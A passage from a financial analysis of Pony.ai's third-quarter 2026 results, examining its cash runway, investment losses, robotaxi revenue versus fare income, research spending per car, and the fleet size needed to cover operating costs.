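Robotrucks still brought in slightly more than robotaxis. Intelligent Solutions includes driving computers that Pony.ai sells for delivery robots and other small vehicles.

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing services and products. Pony.ai made about 18 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue and spent $76.6 million on research, sales and administration. Its revenue rose $19.1 million from a year earlier, but its operating loss fell by only $0.9 million.

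The free cash outflow consists of $60.5 million used in operations and $17.7 million of capital expenditure. Pony.ai had $1,154 million in cash and similar investments at the end of September. At the third quarter's rate, this money would last a little under four years.

Raising more money would be expensive, however. Pony.ai's American shares closed at $3.70 on the day of the results, down from $14.50 at the end of 2025, according to Ifeng. To raise $300 million at the lower price, the company would have to issue about 81 million new shares, equal to almost a fifth of its existing shares, compared with about 21 million at the higher price. If Toyota still owns its 42.5 million shares, their value has also fallen, from HK$5.9 billion at the November 2025 sale price to about HK$1.2 billion at the Hong Kong price the day after the results.

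### Why the net loss doubled

The net loss was about twice the operating loss because Pony.ai lost $77.0 million on trading securities, compared with a gain of $1.8 million a year earlier. Companies revalue these investments at market prices every quarter, so a fall in price adds to their losses even if they sell nothing. Other income of about $9 million offset part of the 2026 loss.

Pony.ai didn't identify the securities. Outside investors in one or more of its subsidiaries bore $30.8 million of the net loss. That amount falls to about $0.4 million when Pony.ai excludes the change in the securities' value and staff share awards. So a partly owned subsidiary probably holds many of the securities, and outside investors absorbed around 40% of the fall in the securities' value.

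The loss has little to do with taxis. The same was true of Pony.ai's first quarterly net profit, in the last quarter of 2025, which Wang attributed mainly to gains on the company's equity investments. The operating loss is a better guide to the business in both quarters. Pony.ai hasn't said how much of these investments it still holds, so more investment losses are possible.

### Robotaxi revenue is not fare income

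Dividing robotaxi revenue by the number of robotaxis is probably not a reliable way to estimate what each car earns. In the third quarter, robotaxi revenue was RMB 119.1 million and the average fleet was about 2,370 cars, assuming it grew steadily. That gives RMB 546 per car per day, far above the RMB 394 that Pony.ai reported for its best day in March.

The cars almost certainly didn't earn that much in fares. Robotaxi revenue also includes car sales to partners, and one sale brings in as much as a busy taxi earns in fares in two years. On the other hand, using the fleet total may make the figure too low, because the total may include cars that aren't yet open to paying passengers and cars whose fares go mostly to partners.

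Pony.ai doesn't publish its fare income, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from its results. The company reports total revenue of $25.2 million from services and $19.4 million from products, such as cars. It attributes the growth in robotruck revenue mainly to freight, which is a service. If all $18.0 million of robotruck revenue came from services, fares and all other services brought in only $7.2 million. At least $10.5 million of the $17.8 million in robotaxi revenue, or 59%, would then have come from products.

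On that assumption, fares across the whole fleet averaged at most about RMB 220 per car per day, below the RMB 299 that Pony.ai needed to break even in Guangzhou. This doesn't disprove the company's claim, because idle and partner-owned cars pull the average down. The upper limit would also be higher if robotruck revenue included some truck sales.

Pony.ai says fares rose by nearly 400% in a year, while total robotaxi revenue rose by 165%. If fares were at the $7.2 million limit, they would account for about half of the growth in robotaxi revenue, and deliveries and other income would account for the rest.

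This matters for judging Pony.ai's annual target of raising robotaxi revenue to 3.5 times the 2025 level, or about $58 million. The company took in $38.4 million in the first nine months, so it needed nearly $20 million in the fourth quarter, about $2 million more than in the third. Selling about 60 more cars than in the third quarter, at RMB 230,000 each, would cover that increase even if the number of rides didn't grow.

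### Can a larger fleet pay for the research?

Pony.ai bases its case for growth on developing its driving system once and using it in every car. Research and development cost $60.1 million in the third quarter, almost the same as a year earlier, while the fleet grew to nearly four times its October 2025 size. Quarterly research and development spending per robotaxi therefore fell from about $83,000 to about $22,000.

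Some research spending grew even though the total was flat. The 2025 figure included a one-off payment of $12.7 million for developing the Gen-7 cars, according to *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven*. Without it, research spending was $47.7 million. If the 2026 quarter had no such payment, the rest of the research budget rose by 26%, still much more slowly than the fleet grew.

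A larger fleet can also raise each car's income. With more cars in an area, passengers wait less and order more often, and each car drives a shorter distance to its next pick-up. Peng says this has raised daily income per car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen even as the fleet has grown. The gain must have a limit, because extra cars eventually take most of their passengers from one another. Outsiders can't tell how close Pony.ai is to that limit without recent figures for orders per car.

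The main difficulty is the number of robotaxis Pony.ai would need to cover its operating expenses, which come to about RMB 2.06 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. If each robotaxi made RMB 100 a day after its direct costs, more than twice the margin in the worked example, the 3,500 cars planned for the end of 2026 would make RMB 128 million a year, or 6% of those expenses. Covering all of the expenses would take about 56,000 cars. Trucks and other products would pay for part of them. At RMB 400 a day, which might be possible in richer countries, 14,000 robotaxis would be enough, but that is still far more than the current fleet.

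Sceptics also question Pony.ai's reliance on product sales for growth. Huxiu calculates that product revenue rose by 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026 and service revenue by 66.0%, mainly because of robotaxi deliveries to partners. Products made up 46.6% of total revenue, up from 39.3%. Pony.ai has to find new buyers every quarter to sustain product revenue, whereas licences and busy taxis bring in recurring revenue.

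Wang answers that cars delivered now will later bring in licence fees and a share of fares. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the cars staying busy. Pony.ai could support it by reporting licence income separately and publishing the number of partners that have reordered.

The unit economics also exclude the cost of entering a new city. Before it earns any fares there, the company has to test the roads, obtain permits, hire ground staff and attract passengers. Suppose this costs RMB 20 million per city (an invented figure). With 175 cars each making RMB 41 a day, Pony.ai would need more than seven years to recover the money, which is longer than the cars would last. With 1,000 cars, it would need about 16 months. A company that runs a few cars in each of 20 cities may therefore lose more than one that runs large fleets in two or three.

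Pony.ai's newer software reduces the engineering work needed in a new city, but it doesn't replace local staff or speed up permits. In Zagreb, its cars drove just over 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand rides between April and October 2026. Three ordinary ride-hailing cars would drive about as far in the same period, so the higher fares abroad have added little to Pony.ai's income so far.
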